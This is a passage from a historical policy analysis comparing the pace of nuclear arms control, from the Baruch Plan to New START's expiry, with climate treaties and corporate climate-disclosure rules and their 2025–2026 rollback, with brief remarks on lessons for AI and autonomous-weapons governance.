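Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan, and Baruch insisted on changing it. In his speech on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to use its veto to escape it. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about punishment or the veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch reasoned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a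 bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debate. He also wanted to begin with a survey of the world's uranium, and his version left most mining and refining to private firms. The United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). Under his plan, governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each state would punish violators under its own laws.

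### What Washington and Moscow disagreed about

Each government wanted the other to make the largest concession first. Gromyko wanted the Americans to disarm before discussing controls, and Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium while the Americans went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, told Truman in July that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have walked out after the early stages having given up very little. An inventory of Soviet atomic plants would also have given the Americans a list of targets.

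The public dispute was about the veto itself, which mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could go to war without the Security Council's permission. If they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help them. But Baruch had repeatedly told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. The Soviet Union and its allies were a small minority in the United Nations, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control body to be American in practice.

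The American monopoly on the bomb lay behind both disputes. The United States tested a bomb at Bikini 17 days after Baruch's speech. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why his plan allowed the Americans to keep making bombs through most of the transition. In October Molotov condemned the plan as an attempt to preserve the monopoly and warned that other countries might have atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else".

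The Soviet position shifted that autumn. Skobeltsyn warned his superiors that they looked as if they opposed any kind of verification. According to David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center and based on papers from Stalin's files, Stalin agreed in November to permanent international control with special inspection bodies. These would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission adopted Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because Moscow could veto them in the Security Council. Talks continued for two more years without result, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

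### Whether agreement was possible in 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing any one would not have saved the plan. The hardest cause to remove was the conflict between inspection and security. American officers wanted to know enough about Soviet industry to rule out a secret bomb, but inspection thorough enough for that would have shown them what to attack. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in any case. Ten months before Baruch spoke, he had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin had understood Truman would not give up his either.

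Many American officials were weak supporters too, because they expected the monopoly to last. Groves wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union "uses axle grease where we use fine lubricating oils", and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next year. A few writers wanted to use the monopoly while it existed. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

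Other people have blamed the terms of the American offer. Wallace did so at the time, and Hatz reports a similar reading by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. The State Department had a more even-handed version, which Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945. It let the two sides begin a new stage before the last was complete. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had told Churchill and Roosevelt to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready, but they rejected his advice at Hyde Park that September.

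Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger case. Better terms would have met the objections that Soviet diplomats raised in public, but Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb. An earlier approach would have told him little, since his spies were already inside the American project. Still, the evidence about his intentions is thin. Gromyko was recalling events in old age, and Zaidi and Dafoe say they had to rely mostly on American history. They also name some circumstances in which agreement might have been possible, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two sides had been equal in both nuclear and conventional arms. By around 1970 the two sides were roughly equal in nuclear arms, and they signed their first limits on missiles soon afterwards.

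### Four agreements, 1957 to 1972

The agreements that Washington and Moscow did reach were much narrower than the plans of 1946.

| Agreement | First serious proposal | Signature | Years from Hiroshima to signature | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | October 1956 | 11 | The agency, at plants it is asked to inspect |
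| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | 18 | Each side, with its own instruments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | 23 | The agency, in countries without nuclear weapons |
| SALT I | January 1964 | May 1972 | 27 | Each side, with its own satellites |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became possible when its founders stopped trying to abolish the bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain with. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for electricity and medicine. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a ban on atomic weapons, then dropped the condition. The agency opened in 1957. It owned no mines and ran no reactors of the kind the consultants had imagined. Rosenthal and Stern explain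 in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* that the agency's early inspections covered particular plants and materials, usually because the exporting country had made inspection a condition of sale.

The campaign against nuclear tests began after an American hydrogen bomb showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout in March 1954. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month later. Formal talks opened in Geneva in 1958, and the American, British and Soviet governments paused their tests for nearly three years while diplomats argued about inspection. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites at least seven times a year, but Khrushchev, the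 Soviet leader, offered two or three.

In August 1962 the Americans and British proposed leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which would have made inspectors unnecessary. The Soviet government refused. In October American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to nuclear war. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. The following June the two governments agreed to install a direct communications link, because messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to finish a partial test ban much like the one Khrushchev had turned down eleven months earlier.

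The Cuban crisis probably hastened a treaty that diplomats had spent five years preparing, since the proposal and the means of detecting tests had barely changed. But Khrushchev had a separate reason to want better relations with Washington, because he was breaking with China, and talks with a Chinese delegation were collapsing in Moscow that July. The treaty did not end the arms race, because the Americans and the Russians continued testing underground. France and China did not sign.

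In 1958 Ireland proposed a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Two years later John F. Kennedy, then running for president, warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to make them by the end of 1964. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and both superpowers came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to themselves. The Soviet Union mainly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and it would not sign a treaty while the United States was promoting a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed partly by Germans. The United States let the fleet plan lapse, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of a treaty.

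The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear states, those that tested a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection. In return, the nuclear states promise to share peaceful technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. By 2023 nine countries had nuclear weapons, and only three of them had acquired them after the treaty came into force. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, though alliances also helped, because countries under American protection had less need of their own bombs.

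According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This seems right, and it also explains why the NPT was easier to agree on than a treaty limiting the superpowers' own arsenals. The superpowers accepted no inspection of their weapons, and most of the treaty's restrictions applied to other countries.

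In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their strategic missiles and bombers, the weapons that could reach the other's homeland. The Soviet Union was far behind, and a freeze would have kept it there. By the end of the decade it had as many long-range land-based missiles as the United States. Both countries had been flying satellites since the early 1960s and could use them to count missile silos, so they no longer needed the inspectors they had disagreed about since 1946.

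On the day the NPT opened for signature, Washington and Moscow announced talks on limiting missiles. Seven weeks later the Soviet army invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called off the talks. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. A treaty limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

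The freeze limited launchers but not warheads. Engineers had just learnt to put several warheads on one missile, and the American strategic arsenal roughly doubled during the 1970s. In the summer of 1972, before the second round of talks, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* gave members of Congress a lesson in how negotiations fail.

### How inspection grew and then declined

The Soviet Union finally allowed American inspectors into its missile bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, 41 years after Baruch's speech. The two governments agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles under each other's observation. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut Soviet military spending, had reversed the policy of refusing foreign inspectors.

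The treaty opened the most productive period for verified arms control, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, an analysis by Wan, Tefera and colleagues from a research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026. The analysis sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how strictly compliance is checked. Under the strictest, an independent body has rights of access. Under weaker ones, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent, or about 50 agreements, have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons. The count gives a minor regional pact the same weight as the NPT, so it measures how often states accept inspection better than how well the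 most dangerous weapons are controlled.

Wan and colleagues infer that timing matters more than technique. They argue that states accept verification when they trust each other enough to negotiate and are vulnerable enough to need it, and that these two conditions coincided late in the Cold War but no longer do. They add that the most durable verification systems came when each side had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. SALT I fits this last claim poorly, because each side could already use satellites to check on the other.

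*Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), which draws on 21 interviews with negotiators and other specialists and a review of ten treaties, reaches a partly different conclusion. Bennett agrees that treaties depend on brief political openings and adds that they need a sense of urgency, often after a disaster or a near miss. But Bennett argues that trust only makes agreement easier, and that states can manage without it when a treaty serves their interests. The test ban supports this view, since Washington and Moscow signed it less than a year after the Cuban crisis. Although they had little trust in each other, they had a draft that diplomats had been working on for years. Bennett found that technical definitions and methods of verification were often ready years or decades before the political opening.

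Signing a treaty may also not be enough, because a state must ratify it before it becomes binding at home. The United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by a second group at the Uppsala sprint (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues), found no sign that stricter verification puts states off ratifying. Drawing on other research and particular cases, the group thinks domestic politics is the more likely obstacle.

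Both groups draw lessons for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) to treaties that states have signed but not ratified. Wan and colleagues are concerned with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They fear a repeat of the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors because major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001. They urge states to follow the example of the cluster bomb treaty before armies come to depend on autonomous weapons. In 2007 a group of willing states left the main negotiating forum, set a two-year deadline and allowed majority votes, and 111 countries eventually signed. This method is quick because it leaves out the states that object. The United States, Russia and China never signed, so the treaty shows how fast like-minded states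 can agree but is weak evidence of how fast rivals can.

The treaties between the largest nuclear powers have been disappearing. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the latter. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

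The United States and Russia have had no binding limits on their strategic forces since New START expired. *After New START* (2026) describes this as the first such gap since the early 1970s, but the SALT I freeze on launchers lapsed in 1977 and no successor came into force until 1994. For much of that time, both governments voluntarily kept roughly to the old limits. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Moscow would again stay within the expired limits for as long as Washington did, but neither side has inspectors to confirm that the other is complying.

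A replacement would be harder to negotiate than SALT was. The United States wants to include China, whose arsenal is growing quickly, and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refuses to join until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. At the end of September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said talks would take so long that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on those words in Geneva in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty.

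## Integrating climate change into existing institutions

At first, governments responded to climate change about as quickly as the United States had responded to the atomic bomb, founding a scientific panel in 1988 and signing a worldwide treaty in 1992. They then spent roughly thirty years trying to get power companies, accountants, stock exchanges and banks to act on the treaty's aim. Each of the main steps took about four years or less to negotiate or draft, but long waits separated them. Since 2025 the European Union and the United States have undone some of what was achieved.

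### A panel and a treaty, 1988 to 1992

According to *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (Kummer Peiry, 2021), scientists became interested in climate change in the late 1960s. At the first World Climate Conference, in 1979, they called on governments to foresee and prevent the harm climate change might do. Governments held more conferences during the 1980s, and in 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

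The IPCC was easy to found because it has no laboratories and no power over anyone. Volunteer scientists assess research that others have published, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. The panel first met in November 1988 and finished its first report in August 1990, so it was ready in under two years, slightly faster than the Atomic Energy Commission.

Kummer Peiry treats the 1990 report as the basis for the treaty talks, because it confirmed the scientific evidence. Negotiators first met in February 1991 and agreed on the text of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change fifteen months later, in May 1992. More than 150 governments signed it at Rio that June, and it came into force in March 1994.

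The negotiators finished quickly partly because they left out the hardest question, whether to set binding limits on emissions. European governments wanted limits, but the American government refused. As a compromise, rich countries said they would aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by the end of the decade, with no penalty for missing the target. The firm obligation was to count and report emissions, which changed the work of some officials in environment ministries and statistical offices and of almost nobody else. Still, negotiators needed those counts before they could bargain over percentage cuts.

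Governments planned to add binding limits to the 1992 climate treaty later, as they had done for the ozone layer with a framework treaty in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They took more than five years to sign the binding Kyoto Protocol and almost thirteen to bring it into force.

### Kyoto, the carbon market and Paris

In Berlin in 1995, the treaty's members accepted that the 1992 aim was too weak and gave themselves two years to negotiate limits for industrial countries. They met that deadline with the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, in which industrial countries promised to cut their combined emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012.

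The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrial world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for more than a third of those emissions. In July 1997, after a long campaign by industry groups, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States and exempted developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, which meant it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in November 2004, and it came into force in February 2005. The first binding limits applied from January 2008, more than fifteen years after Rio.

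A government that accepts a national limit on emissions still has to make somebody in the country emit less. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, proposed a carbon tax in 1992, but a tax needed the consent of every member government and some refused. A market in permits needed only a weighted majority of governments. The Commission suggested one in March 2000, the law passed in October 2003, and trading began in January 2005. Governments issue a limited number of permits, and each operator has to hand in one for every tonne of carbon dioxide it releases. Operators that cut their emissions can sell the permits they don't need.

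The carbon market was the first of these measures to place heavy demands on existing businesses. The operators of some 11,000 power stations and factories had to measure their emissions, pay outsiders to check the figures and decide whether to cut emissions or buy allowances. The EU needed the Kyoto Protocol to be agreed first, because it gave the EU an emissions total to divide up, but the market opened about six weeks before the protocol came into force.

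The carbon market took much longer to work well. Governments had few reliable emissions figures for individual factories at first and gave out more permits than companies needed, so the price fell almost to zero in 2007. The 2008 recession created another surplus, which kept the price under €10 for most of the following decade. The price did not pass €20 until 2018, after lawmakers had agreed to withdraw surplus permits, and it passed €50 in 2021. If readiness means a price high enough to change which fuel a power company burns, the market took about thirteen years to reach it, as long as the American military services took to produce a single plan for nuclear war.

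Governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in 2009. They started again in 2011 and reached the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Under it, every country sets its own target, revises it every five years and reports on progress, but has no legal duty to meet it. The agreement came into force in under eleven months, whereas Kyoto took more than seven years.

Kummer Peiry attributes the Paris Agreement to growing scientific certainty, which by 2015 had persuaded governments that the problem was serious and urgent. That was surely part of the reason, but the agreement was also less demanding of each government than Kyoto had been. Governments wrote their own commitments, and President Obama could join without a Senate vote, though a later president could also leave without one.

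### How climate change reached company reports

None of these treaties covered what companies must tell their shareholders. Before a regulator could ask for emissions figures that investors could compare, companies needed a common way to calculate them. Two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, published one in 2001, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. It divides a company's emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from the company's own chimneys and vehicles, Scope 2 covers those from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers those of its suppliers and customers, which are by far the hardest to measure.

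Financial regulators had little reason to use these figures until someone showed that climate change was part of their job. In April 2015, finance ministers from the G20 group of large economies asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators and central banks, to look into it. Mark Carney, who chaired the board and was also governor of the Bank of England, answered in a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London that September.

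Carney called the problem "the tragedy of the horizon". Central banks look two or three years ahead when they set interest rates, and perhaps a decade ahead when they assess the risk of a financial crisis. Most politicians and executives don't look that far. The worst effects of climate change lie beyond all of these horizons, so the people able to prevent them have little reason to act. Carney then described three ways climate change could harm banks and insurers sooner. Storms and floods could destroy property, victims could sue the companies they held responsible, and a sudden change of policy or technology could make coal mines and oil fields worth far less than their owners' accounts showed. Regulators were already responsible for watching for losses on that scale, so they could start work without a new law.

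His remedy was better information. In December 2015, during the Paris climate talks, the FSB set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) under Michael Bloomberg, with members from banks, insurers, pension funds, accountancy firms and large companies. In June 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures under four headings: how the board oversees climate risk, how the risk affects the company's strategy, how managers deal with it, and what figures and targets they use. It also asked companies to test their plans against several possible futures, including one in which governments hold warming to two degrees.

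The FSB cannot give orders to companies, so the recommendations were voluntary. Finance directors, risk managers and boards had to learn work that had belonged to environmental departments, and they learnt it slowly. In its last survey, in 2023, the task force found that 58 per cent of the large companies it examined made at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures in their reports for 2022, up from 18 per cent in reports for 2020. Only 4 per cent made all 11.

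Britain was among the first countries to put the recommendations into binding rules. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the London stock market, consulted on a rule in March 2020 and adopted it in December. For financial years starting in 2021, companies with the highest class of London listing had to say whether their reports followed the TCFD recommendations and explain any gaps. Parliament then made much of what the TCFD recommended a legal requirement for large companies from April 2022. The regulator could go from consultation to rule in nine months because the task force had already spent eighteen months developing the recommendations and companies had spent three years trying them out.

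The IFRS Foundation, a private body whose accounting standards companies use in more than 140 countries, then announced in November 2021 that it would set up a board to write rules on sustainability. The board issued its climate standard, IFRS S2, in June 2023. The standard kept the task force's four headings, added detail and included Scope 3. It has no legal force until a national regulator adopts it. Australia, for example, applied its own version to its largest companies from January 2025.

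The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, told companies in 2010 that its general rules could already require them to discuss climate change. It proposed detailed rules on 21 March 2022 and adopted them on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. The proposal would have required larger companies to report Scope 3 emissions, but the commissioners dropped this requirement after heavy opposition. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), nearly every company that files reports with the SEC would have had to start complying by the financial year beginning in 2027.

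### How long each step took

The table measures each step from the start of formal negotiation or drafting, or from the first formal proposal, to the adoption of the text.

| Step | Work starts | Adoption | Years | First applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty | February 1991 | May 1992 | 1¼ | March 1994 |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | 2¾ | Limits from January 2008 |
| EU carbon market | March 2000 | October 2003 | 3½ | January 2005 |
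| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | 4 | November 2016 |
| TCFD recommendations | December 2015 | June 2017 | 1½ | Voluntary |
| UK listing rule | March 2020 | December 2020 | ¾ | Financial years from January 2021 |
| EU reporting law | April 2021 | December 2022 | 1¾ | Financial year 2024 |
| IFRS S2 | November 2021 | June 2023 | 1½ | January 2024, where countries adopt it |
| SEC rule | March 2022 | March 2024 | 2 | Never |

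The drafting and negotiation listed in the table took only about 17 of the 33 years between February 1991 and March 2024. The rest was spent waiting for ratification, trying out earlier measures, and making efforts that failed, such as Copenhagen.

Some of the waiting was unavoidable. A protocol needs a treaty to attach to, a carbon market needs an emissions total to divide up, and a regulator that wants comparable figures needs a method of counting. Disclosure rules depended less on the treaties, because a stock market regulator could ask about climate risk before its country had ratified anything. The SEC based its 2010 guidance on general rules it already had, and could have issued similar guidance in the 1990s. But a company then would have had little to report on policy, because hardly any government was limiting companies' emissions. The treaties and the carbon market gave investors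 a reason to ask about climate risk, and Carney's third risk, a sudden change of policy, depends on people expecting governments to act.

The thirty-year figure also depends on the end event. British companies published their first reports under the listing rule in 2022, thirty years after Rio. Counting to the SEC's vote gives almost 32 years, and counting to the first reports under the EU law gives about 33. No detailed climate rule is in force yet for companies on the American stock exchanges, so the time to that event is still unknown.

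### One company's reports in 1992, 2017 and 2024

A company that makes ten million tonnes of cement a year releases around six million tonnes of carbon dioxide from its kilns, more than half from the limestone and the rest from fuel. Few businesses have more to tell investors about climate change. The table shows what such a company had to report if it was based and publicly listed in Britain or in the United States.

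| Year | Listed in London | Listed in New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Nothing about climate | Material costs of obeying environmental laws, none of which limited carbon dioxide |
| 2017 | Total emissions in tonnes, and the main risks to the business | Climate matters only where they were material under general rules |
| 2024 | All of that, plus climate governance, risks, targets and a test against different futures, or an explanation of what was missing | The same as in 2017 |

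In 1992 a shareholder could have read either company's annual report without learning that making cement released carbon dioxide. By 2017 the British company had published its carbon dioxide emissions for four years under a 2013 regulation. It also needed emissions permits for its European kilns, so carbon had a cost in its accounts. The TCFD recommendations, published in June 2017, were voluntary.

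The American company did have to count the emissions of each large plant by 2017. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects and publishes figures from any site that releases more than 25,000 tonnes a year. But the company did not have to put a total in its annual report. American law treats information as "material" if a reasonable investor would consider it important in buying or selling the shares, and the company's lawyers made the first judgement on whether information met that test.

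The SEC's 2024 rule would have required the company to report its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, if material, before subtracting any offsets it had bought, and later to have an outside firm check the figures. The company would also have had to describe its board's oversight of climate risk and list losses above a set threshold from storms, floods and other severe weather. The SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024, 29 days after adopting it, because business groups and several states had challenged it in court. The company's legal duties to investors remained as they were under the 2010 guidance.

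A competitor listed in Paris had the heaviest reporting duties. Its report for 2024 had to follow new European standards with more than a thousand possible data points, covering its workforce, water use and suppliers as well as its emissions.

### What governments have undone since 2025

#### The European Union

The first companies published reports under the EU law in early 2025. On 26 February, before many of them had reported, the European Commission proposed to narrow the law. Member governments and the European Parliament took under seven weeks to agree to postpone the start for companies that had not begun reporting. Fondazione OIC's *Directive (EU) No 2025/794 of 14 April 2025* (2025) gives the resulting law. The governments and Parliament took until December to agree on the larger changes.

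The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits compulsory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The original law would have reached companies with as few as around 250 employees. PRI (2025), a network of investors, estimated that around 90 per cent of the companies would drop out, leaving about 5,000. The directive took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026). Companies that had already started reporting but now fall below the threshold can be excused for 2025 and 2026.

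Companies that must still report have less to disclose. The European Commission's *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026) announced shorter standards on 3 July. They remove more than 60 per cent of the compulsory data points, according to *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026), a notice from Poland's audit regulator, PANA. XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* reported that the shorter standards are now law. They apply to financial years from January 2027, although companies may use them a year early. The European Union also dropped a plan to make auditors check the reports more strictly, and gave suppliers with up to 1,000 employees the right to refuse requests for information that go beyond a short voluntary standard.

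The EU took 20 months to pass the original reporting law and 12 to narrow it. A companion law, which makes large companies look for environmental and human rights abuses among their suppliers, was cut back even sooner after it passed. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) notes that this law took two years to negotiate and had been law for less than a year when the Commission proposed to cut it back. The amended version applies from July 2029 to companies with more than 5,000 employees and no longer requires them to adopt a plan for cutting their emissions.

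The 90 per cent figure overstates how much the retreat matters for the climate, since the biggest companies have the largest effect on the environment and are still covered. The reason given for the change matters more for how long the remaining rules will last. The directive quotes a 2024 report on European competitiveness by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, which called the reporting rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU kept its climate targets but cut the paperwork because companies found it expensive. Any rule that works by adding to the ordinary work of thousands of firms gives all of them a reason to complain.

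#### The American disclosure rule

After President Trump took office in January 2025, control of the SEC passed to commissioners who opposed its climate disclosure rule, and on 27 March they voted to stop defending it in court. They did not repeal it, which would have required them to publish a proposal, take public comments and justify their decision, and could have led to lawsuits. In July the SEC asked the appeals court to rule on the case anyway, a step that Harvard Law School's account calls unusual. A ruling against the rule would have spared the SEC from having to repeal it. In September the judges declined and put the case on hold, saying the agency was responsible for deciding whether to rescind, change or defend its rules.

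The SEC proposed to repeal the rule on 29 May 2026. By then the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the groups that had sued over the rule, had asked the court to strike it down without waiting for the repeal. The public had until 3 August to comment. Chemnick (2026) reported in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* that managers of public pension funds were among those who objected, because the rule would give investors information they cannot always get elsewhere. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), a note for companies, predicted a final vote before the end of the year and advised them to keep their reporting systems until then. Investor advocates question whether the repeal is legal, so it may itself end up in court, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

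The SEC suspended its climate disclosure rule within a month of adopting it, but more than two years later it had still only proposed to repeal it. Repealing an American rule is slow because it requires the same kind of procedures as writing one. Those procedures have kept the text of the rule in place, but no company has ever had to comply with it.

How long the repeal lasts will depend on the reasons for it. The SEC argues that the rule was bad policy and that Congress never gave the agency the power to make it. If the rule was only bad policy, a later commission could write another one. The legal argument would be much harder to undo. The Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 items that a company selling shares to the public must disclose, such as its business, debts and directors' pay, and lets the SEC add others that are necessary or appropriate "in the public interest or for the protection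 of investors". The commissioners who adopted the rule relied on that general wording, but the current ones argue that any addition must resemble the items already listed. Dewey (2026) describes this as a narrow reading of the agency's powers, with consequences beyond climate. If a court accepted it, a future SEC would probably need a new law from Congress before it could try again. No court has ruled on the question yet.

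#### The Paris Agreement

The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 and has since left it twice. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement barred members from giving notice in its first three years, so the United States did not leave until November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021, thirty days after filing the papers. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

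In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 framework treaty and from the IPCC. The country had stayed in the treaty through every change of government since the Senate approved it in October 1992. Withdrawal from the treaty takes effect a year after formal notice. A later president who wanted to rejoin might need the Senate's approval again, although lawyers disagree about whether the 1992 approval would still count.

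#### What companies still report

Companies still discuss climate change in their annual reports. SEC staff searched almost 88,000 reports filed between 2016 and 2025 for terms such as "climate change" and "greenhouse gas". The share using any of these terms has risen since 2016, particularly from 2021. Among the largest companies it was 79 per cent in 2024 and 81 per cent in 2025, the year the SEC stopped defending its climate disclosure rule. Among the smallest it was 33 per cent in both years. The staff also cite a separate count, which found that more than 90 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in 2024, mostly without any federal rule requiring them to tell investors.

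The figures suggest that some of the integration survives without the rule. They are weak evidence of how much survives, because a report that mentions greenhouse gases once counts the same as one with a full table of emissions. Many companies were also preparing for federal, EU or California rules at the time of the staff's count. The SEC uses the figures to argue that the rule is unnecessary. Smaller companies report far less. In another of the staff's samples, only 23 per cent of 5,391 companies disclosed Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions for 2023.

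The American cement company may soon have to report less than it did in 2017. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending compulsory emissions reports for most industries, including cement, and delaying the rest until 2034. But if the company does enough business in California, a 2023 state law still requires it to publish its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in 2026 and its Scope 3 emissions in 2027. A federal appeals court blocked a related state law on climate risks in November 2025 but let this one stand while the lawsuits continue.

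## Why some adaptation was fast and some slow

The contrast of five years against thirty shrinks once each kind of adaptation stands beside its counterpart.

| Kind | Nuclear weapons | Years | Climate change | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 | First IPCC meeting to the Rio treaty, 1992 | 3½ |
| Agreement | Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, 1970 | 24½ | Rio to the Paris Agreement, 2015 | 23½ |
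| Integration | Hiroshima to a law on liability for reactor accidents, 1957 | 12 | Rio to the SEC's disclosure rule, 2024 | 31¾ |
| Integration | Hiroshima to compensation for radiation victims, 1990 | 45 | | |

Rio counts as a founding because the treaty set up a permanent secretariat and a yearly conference of governments. No row has a sixfold gap between the nuclear and climate times. Nuclear and climate diplomats took almost equally long to reach a general agreement, although the Paris Agreement requires much less of its members than the nuclear agreement does. The integration rows could support either side, depending on which nuclear law is used.

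Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress created a commission to own the country's fissile material and make its bombs. No government has given a climate agency that kind of control over coal, oil and gas.

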